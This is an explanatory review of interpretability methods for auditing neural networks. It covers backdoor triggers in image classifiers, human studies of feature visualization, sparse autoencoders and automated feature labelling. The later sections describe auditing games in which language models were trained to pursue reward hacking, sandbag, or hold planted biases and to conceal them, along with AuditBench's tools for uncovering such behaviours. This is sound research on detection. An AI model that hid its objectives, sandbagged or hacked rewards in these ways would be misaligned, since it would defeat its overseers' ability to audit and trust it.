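The main test covered nine tools that synthesize or select images without needing an example of the trigger. Four were versions of feature visualization. Most of the others search for a patch that changes the network's answer to the target class when pasted into a photograph. The best of them, called robust feature-level adversaries, adjusts the internal activations of an image generator so that the patch looks like an object instead of noise.

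For every trigger, 100 people saw ten pictures from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. There were ten surveys, one for each of the nine tools and one with all the pictures together, with 1,000 people in total. The next table shows how often each trigger worked on the network, and how often people identified it with the best version of feature visualization, with robust feature-level adversaries, and with all nine tools at once.

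| Trigger | Type | Trigger works | Feature visualization | Robust adversaries | All nine tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | Patch | 95.8% | 97% | 62% | 70% |
| Clownfish | Patch | 93.3% | 75% | 93% | 73% |
| Green star | Patch, one class | 98.0% | 73% | 37% | 55% |
| Strawberry | Patch, one class | 92.0% | 1% | 10% | 35% |
| Jaguar | Style | 98.1% | 21% | 1% | 12% |
| Elephant skin | Style | 100% | 0% | 16% | 4% |
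| Jellybeans | Style, one class | 96.0% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| Wood grain | Style, one class | 82.0% | 0% | 26% | 7% |
| Fork | Natural feature | 30.8% | 83% | 98% | 88% |
| Apple | Natural feature | 38.7% | 69% | 61% | 94% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | 37.2% | 25% | 99% | 96% |
| Doughnut | Natural feature | 42.8% | 4% | 61% | 45% |
| *Average* | | | 37% | 47% | 49% |

With all nine tools, people identified natural features 81 per cent of the time on average, patches 58 per cent and styles 8 per cent. The result for styles is worse than guessing, so the pictures must have made people more likely to choose wrong answers.

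Results depend heavily on the version of feature visualization used. The 37 per cent in the table is for a version that draws the image with a small pattern-generating network and maximizes the output unit for the target class. A version closer to the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*, which builds the image from waves of different frequencies, averaged 12 per cent, no better than guessing. Visualizing the ten inner units that contributed most to the target class also did worse than visualizing the output unit, with 24 per cent for the better version. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that learning about a model's overall behaviour from selected inner units is hard, since many units together usually recognize a trigger.

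The test was easier than a real audit because the team supplied the target class and, where it mattered, the class of photograph to alter. Without that information, an auditor of an ImageNet classifier would have 1,000 possible targets to visualize and, for triggers limited to one class, almost a million pairs of classes. The eight options also made the task easier.

### Guessing four secret triggers

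*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition in which entrants had no options to choose from. They could use any method to identify four further natural-feature triggers that the organizers had kept secret, in the same network. Two of the five entries found all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two found three, and one found only the spoon. In total, 15 of 20 guesses were correct, even though the triggers worked in only 18 to 40 per cent of images.

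This is the best result for visual tools in any of these tests, but both winning entries used more than pictures of a single model. One was *TextCAVs*, which ranks words instead of drawing images. It converts the name of a concept into a direction in the network's activation space and measures how sensitive a class is to that direction. *TextCAVs* (2024) presents the four discoveries as an example of interactive debugging, where an expert tests one idea after another. The method's automatic version looks for concepts that affect the faulty network but not a clean one trained on the same photographs. The other winning entry, by Yun and colleagues, also compares the faulty network with a clean one, and it set a new record on the original 12 triggers.

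A developer auditing a new model has no clean copy of it. Someone who suspects that an outsider tampered with a model might have one, for example if the original is public, but a fault that arises in normal training would probably be in every copy.

Another entry, by Tagade and Rumbelow, did not use this comparison. They synthesized images for each target class and tried to avoid building in assumptions about what a picture should look like. Maximizing the class score tended to produce the ordinary features of the class and hide the trigger, as might happen with the rifle class in the auditing game. Changing the objective helped only partly, and they guessed three of the four secret triggers. No entry solved the problem of style triggers, and Casper and colleagues say people may be unable to recognize such triggers in a picture.

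### Where the results on backdoors disagree

Denain and Steinhardt found that saliency methods separated images with a trigger from images without one almost perfectly. Casper and colleagues, however, found that most saliency methods marked the trigger no better than an edge detector did. Denain and Steinhardt cite a 2020 study by Lin and colleagues in which most saliency methods failed to locate triggers, and note that it used more sophisticated backdoors than theirs.

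The main reason for the disagreement is that the teams asked different questions.

| | Denain and Steinhardt | Adebayo and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about saliency maps | Does this image produce an unusual map? | Does the map mark the cue, and would a user notice a fault? | Does the map mark the trigger's exact position? |
| Comparison | 12 normal models | A normal model and an ideal map | An edge detector |
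| Who judges | A distance measure | A similarity measure and 200 people | A correlation |
| Share of training data altered | 30 to 50% for half the backdoors | Images of one class | One image in 3,000 for each patch |
| Result | Near-perfect on backdoors | Good on a visible cue that the user suspects, with many false alarms | Only occlusion reliably beats the baseline |

A backdoored network's map might turn into scattered specks whenever the trigger appears. Denain and Steinhardt would count this as a success because the map would look very different from those of normal networks, but Casper and colleagues would count it as a failure because the specks would hardly overlap with the trigger. Comparison with normal networks also removes features that all the maps share, such as the outline of the main object. An auditor with only one network can't make this comparison and sees the outline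 and the trigger together.

Denain and Steinhardt's backdoors were also often much heavier, as they acknowledge. Casper and colleagues varied the colour and position of their patches, added noise and blurred the edges so that the network would learn the picture in the patch and couldn't rely on a sharp border. This probably also made the trigger harder to locate.

The results on detecting a backdoor *without* the trigger conflict less. Denain and Steinhardt's caricatures could flag a backdoored model but mostly could not flag the affected images. The synthesis tools of Casper and colleagues could often show the trigger once the team supplied the target class. An auditor might combine the two methods, though nobody in these studies tried it.

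### Whether planted faults are easier to find than natural ones

Planted faults are likely to be easier to find than natural ones, so a tool that misses planted faults would probably miss natural ones too. Casper and colleagues note that planting a trigger usually creates a very strong association, so finding one may be much easier than finding a real bug. Adebayo and colleagues kept only networks that followed the planted cue in more than 85 per cent of cases. The experimenters also chose cues that people can name, such as a strawberry or a hospital tag, whereas a natural fault may involve a texture or camera setting that has no name.

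The strength of the association seems to matter less than one would expect, however. In the experiment with 12 triggers, the styles worked in 82 to 100 per cent of images, but people almost never identified them. The natural features worked in only 31 to 43 per cent and were the easiest to find, apparently because they were objects, which a tool can draw and a person can recognize. Faults that arise in ordinary training might be just as easy to find if they involve objects, and just as hard if they resemble styles, as reliance on an X-ray machine's contrast does.

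In one respect, a backdoor is harder to find than most natural faults, because its trigger is absent from ordinary data and the auditor never comes across it by accident. The source tag on the horse photographs was common enough that anyone who drew enough heatmaps would eventually have found it. The spurious cues in Adebayo and colleagues' test would also have appeared in ordinary training images, but their CCM measure excludes those images, so the test is stricter than many real audits.

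The study with 12 triggers also contains a small test on natural faults, which nobody had planted. SNAFUE, one of its nine tools, searches about 265,000 natural image patches for ones that make a network give a chosen wrong answer. Earlier research had found nine cases in which pasting one natural object into a photograph fools an ImageNet classifier, including three from the study of activation atlases. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine without human help, and in most cases they resembled the ones people had found. It also found new ones, such as cats that make the network mistake a photocopier for a printer. However, the team again specified which two classes the network should confuse.

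Newer tools use image generators and language to look for natural faults. *DEXTER* (2025) generates images and written explanations for a classifier's classes. For the class "dog sled" in one version of ResNet-50, it produced pictures of the spurious features the network relies on, and none of the class's five most important features includes a sled. Its user study asked 100 people how well such pictures matched what the classifier attends to, which is easier than finding a fault nobody has mentioned. *UNBOX* (2026) searches without the training data or the model's internals. It keeps rewriting a prompt for an image generator until the classifier is as confident as possible, and the words left in the prompt can name backgrounds or objects that shouldn't matter. The paper illustrates this with examples. Both tools would suit a blinded test like the one Adebayo and colleagues ran, with users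 who don't know whether the model has a fault.

Security researchers have developed ways to find backdoors without relying on a person to interpret a picture. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers two of them. One analyses a model's weights directly. The other, trigger inversion, searches for the input change that sets off the backdoor, but it needs care when the trigger is large or complex. TABOR, an inversion method and one of the nine tools Casper and colleagues tested, had worked for triggers of a few pixels, but people using its pictures identified the 12 triggers only 18 per cent of the time.

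Auditors also know more about planted faults than they would about natural ones. Entrants in the competition knew that the network contained exactly four more triggers, so they knew when to stop looking. Someone auditing an ordinary model doesn't know how many faults it has, or whether it has any.

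## Whether people can read the pictures as models grow

The fifth premise is that people can read the pictures of a very large model and review enough of them. Researchers test whether someone can read the pictures by showing them pictures of a unit and asking how it will respond to photographs they haven't seen, which a person who understands the unit should be able to predict.

### Guessing how a unit will respond

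Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, applied the test to units inside GoogLeNet. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that activate a unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. With images synthesized by the method from *Feature Visualization*, participants were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With ordinary photographs, which the team included only as a baseline, they were right 92 per cent of the time, answered 3.7 seconds faster on average and felt more confident. When the only reference was one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 65 per cent with synthesized images and 73 per cent with photographs.

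The study was small, with 10 people in the main experiment and 23 in a second one. People with experience of such networks did no better than lay people, so training is unlikely to close the gap. Units that Olah and colleagues had singled out as readable were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

The comparison somewhat favours photographs, because participants chose between photographs from the same collection as the reference photographs. An auditor also cares about inputs that the collection lacks. Ordinary photographs can't show a planted smiley-face trigger, for example, but nearly all the people Casper and colleagues tested recognized it from the best synthesized images.

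In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same task to test 767 units from nine networks on more than 1,900 crowd workers. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some networks were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images.

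People scored around 80 per cent on every network when they had photographs as references, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old by then. Synthesized images helped less than photographs on every network where the team tried them, and tended to help less on more accurate networks. Training on the larger dataset did not make networks easier to read overall, though in the two networks trained on it, later layers were easier to read than earlier ones.

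These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which one photograph is among the most activating in ImageNet and the other is among the least. When the team instead used photographs from the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the others, accuracy dropped sharply with reference photographs and fell almost to chance with synthesized images. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so the slightly weaker photographs probably didn't involve a different kind of response. Geirhos and colleagues had proved that a unit's strongest response need not reveal how it behaves between its extremes, and this experiment suggests that in practice it often doesn't.

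### A flaw in the task

Participants can sometimes choose correctly without understanding what the unit responds to. For example, if the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, the other photograph must be the answer.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They reran the task for two of the nine networks, replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit. If the task measured only understanding, people should have scored 50 per cent.

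| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the original study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 23 | 26 |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57% | 57% |

ResNet-50 had looked more readable, but subtracting each network's baseline puts ViT-B/32 ahead. Psychologists often correct for guessing by also dividing the difference by the most that a person could have gained, which is 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32. By that measure, the two networks are practically level. Under either correction, the original three-point gap is no evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to read, and the other small gaps in the 2023 study are equally doubtful. The sharp drop on the harder task is more reliable because it compares each network with itself.

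### Where a feature is and what it is

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two new tasks, and single units with features from sparse autoencoders. They tested six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, trained on labelled categories. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections without such labels and serve as the basis for many applications. Of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with text.

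For each model, the team selected the three features that mattered most to the classification of each of 559 ImageNet images. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Participants saw a synthesized image of a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active in those photographs.

In the first task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The team compared the click with a heatmap from RISE, a black-box method that hides random parts of the image. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

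$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\, p / p_\mu & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2pt] 0.5 + 0.5\, \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If 70 per cent of the pixels are below average and the click beats 85 per cent of them, the score is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.15/0.3 = 0.75$. A person who clicked at random would average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the share of pixels below average. That is 0.4 in this example, rather than the 0.5 the team treats as chance, so the baseline isn't quite the same for all models.

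In the second task, participants described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is how well a description fitted the photographs, as scored by a separate image-and-text model, with unrelated descriptions scoring about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, as scored by a language model. After excluding people who failed quality checks, the team had about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The table gives average confidence and median scores for the other measures. The click score is out of 100.

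| Model | Training | Click | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised, smaller | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

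All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on all three measures of readability. The size of the gap is less certain. When the team scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The team also selected features by their importance for ImageNet categories, which may have helped the supervised models because they learn from labelled categories.

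People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt surest about DINOv2, whose features ranked last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the six models, the correlation between confidence and plausibility was only 0.34. An auditor who finds a picture easy to name therefore can't assume the name is right.

Colin and colleagues tested six models and found no significant correlation between readability and performance at classifying images, dividing them into regions or telling objects apart. They conclude that readability and performance are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish this, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant. The correlations for classifying images and dividing them into regions ran from −0.48 to −0.77, so the data are also consistent with a real tendency for stronger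 models to be harder to read.

Readability did correlate with locality, the degree to which a feature is active in one small area rather than across the image. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score and 0.99 with plausibility. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored nearly nine points higher than DINOv2 on clicks. This suggests developers could train for readability, but the correlations come from only six models and may have other causes.

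### What the results mean for Olah's conjecture

Olah conjectured that networks become easier to read as they get stronger, up to roughly human level. Neither study found that improvement. The best support for it comes from only one pair of models. ViT-B beat the smaller ViT-S on clicks and agreement, but their plausibility scores were almost identical. Neither study included AlexNet, so their results don't contradict Olah's own comparison of it with GoogLeNet.

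A defender of the conjecture could reply that these models are already past the peak. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which work well but make no sense to people. But if we take an improvement to mean that models are approaching human level and a decline to mean that they have passed it, no result can count against the conjecture. To test it, someone would have to say where on the curve a model belongs before seeing the result.

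We can't tell from these studies what happens in capable models. They tested vision encoders, networks that turn images into numbers for further use, and nearly all of Colin and colleagues' models were the same modest size. A 200-billion-parameter language model, like the one in Katanforoosh's lecture, is more than 2,000 times the size of the largest network in the 2023 study. It also has to represent concepts that no photograph shows, such as a promise or a deadline. People might find these concepts easier to name than a patch of texture, or much harder.

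### Why single neurons are hard to read

The 2023 study examined single units, which may have made its networks look less readable than they are. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how one neuron often represents many unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

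A network with four neurons can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Snow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Face | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When only one feature is present, later layers can identify it from the active pair. This fails when several are present at once, because a dog with a face activates the same four neurons as a car with text. The scheme therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. A real network has thousands of neurons, which allow a great many combinations that barely interfere with one another.

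An auditor who collects the photographs that most activate neuron 1 will find dogs, cars and lawns. A synthesized image may show only one of these, or a mixture. No neuron stands for "text" alone, so an auditor who suspects that the network reads labels can't confirm it by finding a text neuron. Switching off neuron 2 would impair the detection of dogs and snow as well as text.

Language models have the same problem. OpenAI researchers asked GPT-4 to write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. According to the post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, fewer than 2 per cent. Superposition may be only part of the reason, because a neuron can also respond to several things when features point in directions that don't line up with single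 neurons, even if there are enough neurons for all the features. Some neurons may also have no pattern that anyone can recognize.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features themselves. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, it approximates the activations $x$ as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a strength $f_i \ge 0$, plus a constant $b$. Training minimizes

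$$\Big\| x - b - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes using many features. If the activations for a dog are $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and every direction has length 1, an autoencoder with one direction for each neuron needs two features of strength 1, and the second sum is 2. With a direction for "dog", it needs one feature of strength $\sqrt{2}$, and the sum is about 1.41, so the penalty is lower than with the two neurons.

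Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries of features explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. Someone who read every feature perfectly could still miss whatever is in the unexplained variance.

### How long it would take to look at everything

Recovering features makes each picture clearer but greatly increases the number of pictures. Most of the dictionaries in Colin and colleagues' study contain 7,680 features. At one minute a feature, a person would need 128 hours to look at all of them, a little over three working weeks. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million features, which would take

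$$\frac{34{,}000{,}000}{60 \times 2{,}000} \approx 283$$

working years of 2,000 hours each, and it covers only one layer of the model.

About 65 per cent of those features are dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Leaving them out reduces the work to about 99 years. But an auditor looking for a backdoor has reason to keep them in, since a feature for a rare trigger could easily be inactive in ordinary text. Whether a feature seems dead also depends on the sample. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that 15 per cent of the features in one dictionary were never active in 10 million tokens of web text, but only 1 per cent in a sample closer to the model's training data.

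*DECODE* (2026) calls manual inspection infeasible for dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144 features. At a minute per feature, inspecting the largest dictionary would take one person a little over two working years, which is too much for most research teams but not for a large company. The thousand auditors Olah once imagined could finish even the 283 years of work in about 14 weeks. At 16 dollars an hour, roughly what Colin and colleagues paid their participants, that would cost about 9 million dollars.

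A minute is only long enough for a first impression, and people's impressions of DINOv2 were confident and often wrong. Checking whether people understand a unit costs more. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that their test would cost about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet. At that price per unit, testing 34 million features would cost about $120 million. If Segerie is right that no feature is good or bad in itself, auditors would still have to find out what the model does with each one.

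### Having a model write the labels

Researchers now mostly have language models do the first inspection. This is a practical form of the assisted reader that Hubinger thought might keep up with stronger models. Paulo and colleagues use a three-step pipeline.

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a second language model 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the active words marked, and ask for a description.
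3. Give the description to a language model acting as scorer, which has to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.

Writing the descriptions would cost an estimated $200 per million features, or $6,800 for 34 million. Scoring them for accuracy costs more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), descriptions of 540 features cost about $5 to write and $45 to score. At that rate, scoring descriptions of 34 million features would cost nearly $3 million.

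Paulo and colleagues found that a labelling model shown only the passages that activate a feature most strongly often writes a precise description that fails for weaker activations. If it sees passages from the whole range of activation strengths, the description can become too vague to mean anything. A feature that Templeton and colleagues call "Golden Gate Bridge" illustrates the first problem. Its strongest activations are almost all references to the bridge, but *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge, and that such names give a false sense of security. People in the 2023 study also understood a unit's strongest responses much better than slightly weaker ones.

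Some features are easier to describe by what they cause than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it fits no simple description. They therefore also score descriptions by intervention. They activate the feature artificially and test whether the scorer finds the description more likely after reading what the model then writes. This score is more useful to an auditor because it tests descriptions of the feature's effect on behaviour.

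### How accurate the labels are

Several studies report that automatic scorers agree with people. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini and human annotators predicted when each of 30 features would be active, and their predictions matched 97.3 per cent of the time. In *From Input to Output* (2026), an automatic plausibility score agreed with one annotator on 38 of 40 features and with another on 37. These results support using a model in place of a human judge, but the model and the human could both rate the same wrong description as plausible.

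Researchers can also compare a scorer's predictions with the feature's actual activity, as in the third step of the pipeline. In the preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored results for 500 random features of the small version of GPT-2 on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their descriptions. The scorer, a language model, sees a passage with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description. The scorers were right 83.8 per cent of the time, with equal weight given to passages with and without the feature.

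Chen found a rule that outscored the language models without using the description. It answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark, and it was right 97.9 per cent of the time. The rule works because the software usually cut each active passage so that the strongest activation fell on the ninth of 17 tokens. Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the program's code. If the marks in inactive passages fell at random places instead, the rule would score 88.0 per cent, still above the language models.

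The language models may not have used this shortcut. In the few passages where going by position would have given the wrong answer, they rarely did so. The 83.8 per cent is still weak evidence for the descriptions, because a scorer can do better without them.

Chen then cut passages at random places, which removes the clue, and asked a commercial model called Jev to predict from the description how active each of 49 features would be at every token. The average correlation with the true activity was 0.331, compared with 0.013 when Jev received another feature's description. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in activity. The correlation also depends on the predicting model's skill as well as the description's quality, and an openly available model reached only 0.194.

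Other teams are trying to improve the descriptions. *Semantic Regexes* replaces free text, which is often vague and inconsistent, with a structured language of patterns. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it, so the trained system needs no example passages. This might help with features that are never active in the sample, which the usual pipeline can't describe, but a description would be hard to check without text that activates the feature.

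Nobody will read all 34 million descriptions either. An auditor will probably search them for words such as "deception" or "sabotage", and can then miss an important feature because its description is misleading. If only 1% of the descriptions were badly wrong, 340,000 features would be mislabeled.

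## How audits of large language models work and what they find

Feature visualization doesn't carry over easily from images to text because it relies on brightness varying continuously. Words are discrete, so a search can't change "dog" slightly towards "wolf". Auditors of language models therefore mostly study a unit or feature by collecting the real text that activates it most.

### From pictures of units to features and graphs

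Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that work on vision models between 2014 and 2020 found neurons for recognizable things such as wheels and cars, and showed how some of them fit together. The car detector, for instance, responds to active wheel detectors below the car. When he, Olah and others founded Anthropic and began studying language models, they found that most neurons were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders later gave them features that were easier to name, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent.

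An auditor typically sees such a feature as a list of passages, with highlights on the words where the feature is most active. These passages serve the same purpose as the dataset images that Olah and colleagues compared with their synthesized ones, and the strongest examples can mislead in the same way. Without synthesized examples, the auditor can't see a pattern that no passage in the sample contains.

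An attribution graph extends the idea behind saliency maps by also scoring the steps between input and output. Its nodes are input words, active features and possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node contributes to a later one. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with a "capital" feature to produce "Austin".

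A small calculation shows what the graph adds. Let $D$, $T$ and $C$ be the strengths of the features for Dallas, Texas and "capital", and let two models compute the score for "Austin" as

$$y_1 = 2T + C \;\text{ with }\; T = 1.5D, \qquad\qquad y_2 = 3D + C.$$

With $D = 2$ and $C = 1$, both scores are 7. A map that scores only the inputs gives 6 points to Dallas and 1 to "capital" in both cases. But the first model infers the state, while the second has memorized a link between the two cities. An attribution graph shows the difference, because the path from Dallas goes through Texas in the first model and directly to the answer in the second.

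The auditor can check the graph by setting $T$ to zero. The first score falls to 1, and the second stays at 7 even if that model has an active Texas feature. Hilton and colleagues ran the same kind of test by removing the buzzsaw direction from the CoinRun agent. Auditors can also strengthen a feature by replacing the activations $x$ with $x + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is a number they choose. Anthropic did this with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and the altered model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Such interventions partly answer Segerie's objection that no feature is good or bad in itself.

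Visual explanation tools cover only part of a model. Amodei believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet holds roughly 3 per cent of them at most. By 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. An attribution graph also can't show a step if the dictionary has no feature for it.

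### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues played the auditing game with a language model. They gave it the objective of reward hacking, earning reward in ways the developers did not intend, and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found the objective. Amodei, whose company ran the exercise, adds that some teams used interpretability tools productively.

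So internal tools can contribute to a blinded audit of a language model. It is less clear that the teams needed them, because showing this would require comparing teams that differed only in their tools. The sample is also small, and three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. The same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

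For some faults, access to the internals may matter more. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In that game, black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This makes sense, because a model that hides a skill can give the same wrong answers as a model that lacks it.

Anthropic researchers then replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. But the researchers still used the model Marks and colleagues had made, and a tool that works on one model may not work on others.

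### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test tools on a wider range of models. The models in their main experiments are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

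The team taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that had it. The team then made two copies of each model and trained one weakly and the other strongly to conceal the behaviour, which produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Both kinds of training greatly reduced how often the models admitted to the behaviour, and the stronger kind reduced it more, but the models still displayed the behaviour.

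The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model that works as an agent. It can always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it has one additional tool. It stops after writing 25,000 tokens, and another language model judges whether any of its ten guesses is right. The team ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

Five of the tools are white-box:

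- *Sparse autoencoder*: lists the features that are most active while the model processes 50 general questions. A language model first discards places where the active features have no common theme.
- *Logit lens*: converts the activations of an intermediate layer directly into word predictions, as if that layer were the last.
- *Activation oracle*: a language model that describes another model's activations in words.
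- *Honesty steering*: adds a direction computed from the difference between honest and dishonest answers.
- *Prefill steering*: adds a direction computed from the difference between openings that invite a confession and ordinary ones.

The black-box tools change how the investigator prompts the model. The investigator can write the first words of the model's answer (prefilling), have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text with no chat format. In the scaffolded version of each tool, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results.

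| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Black-box tools that the investigator operates itself | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The value of the white-box tools depended on how the team had trained the target. The next table gives their average effect.

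| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, up from 40.2% with chat alone |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | About 34%, nearly the same as with chat alone |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower than with chat alone |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower than with chat alone |

Even in the first row, the gain is one extra success in about 15 runs. On the same models, scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time. This tool has a model continue plain text, which gave it an advantage because these models had learned their behaviour from documents. Its lead mostly disappeared on the models trained with both demonstrations and stronger concealment training, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

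Activation oracles and prefill steering were the best white-box tools, each beating ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder gave little benefit on any class of model. Honesty steering made the audits worse because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

### When a feature gives the auditor a lead

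The sparse autoencoder did make a difference in one case. One of the document-trained models is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific laws. The investigator found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, because features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy until the bias became visible. This is the benefit described in the fourth premise, since the tool suggested a topic that the investigator would otherwise rarely have explored.

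Other tools did better on the same model. The activation oracle led to 14 successes, while scaffolded prefilling and text completion each led to 15. The team developed its tools using 12 models, including this one, so the tools may work better on it than on a new one.

None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. When the investigator could have the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated staff from different AI companies. The autoencoder tool probably failed because it reads activations on general questions, where a feature that responds to Anthropic researchers may never be active. Saliency maps have the same limitation.

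### Why useful evidence may not help the investigator

During development, the team scored tools by whether their output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that scored well barely improved the full audits. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause is that the investigator often doesn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the investigator never used it, so even a perfect tool could have helped in only a third of them. On the document-trained models whose behaviour was reliably revealed by scaffolded text completion, the investigator with the plain version succeeded in about 15 per cent of runs.

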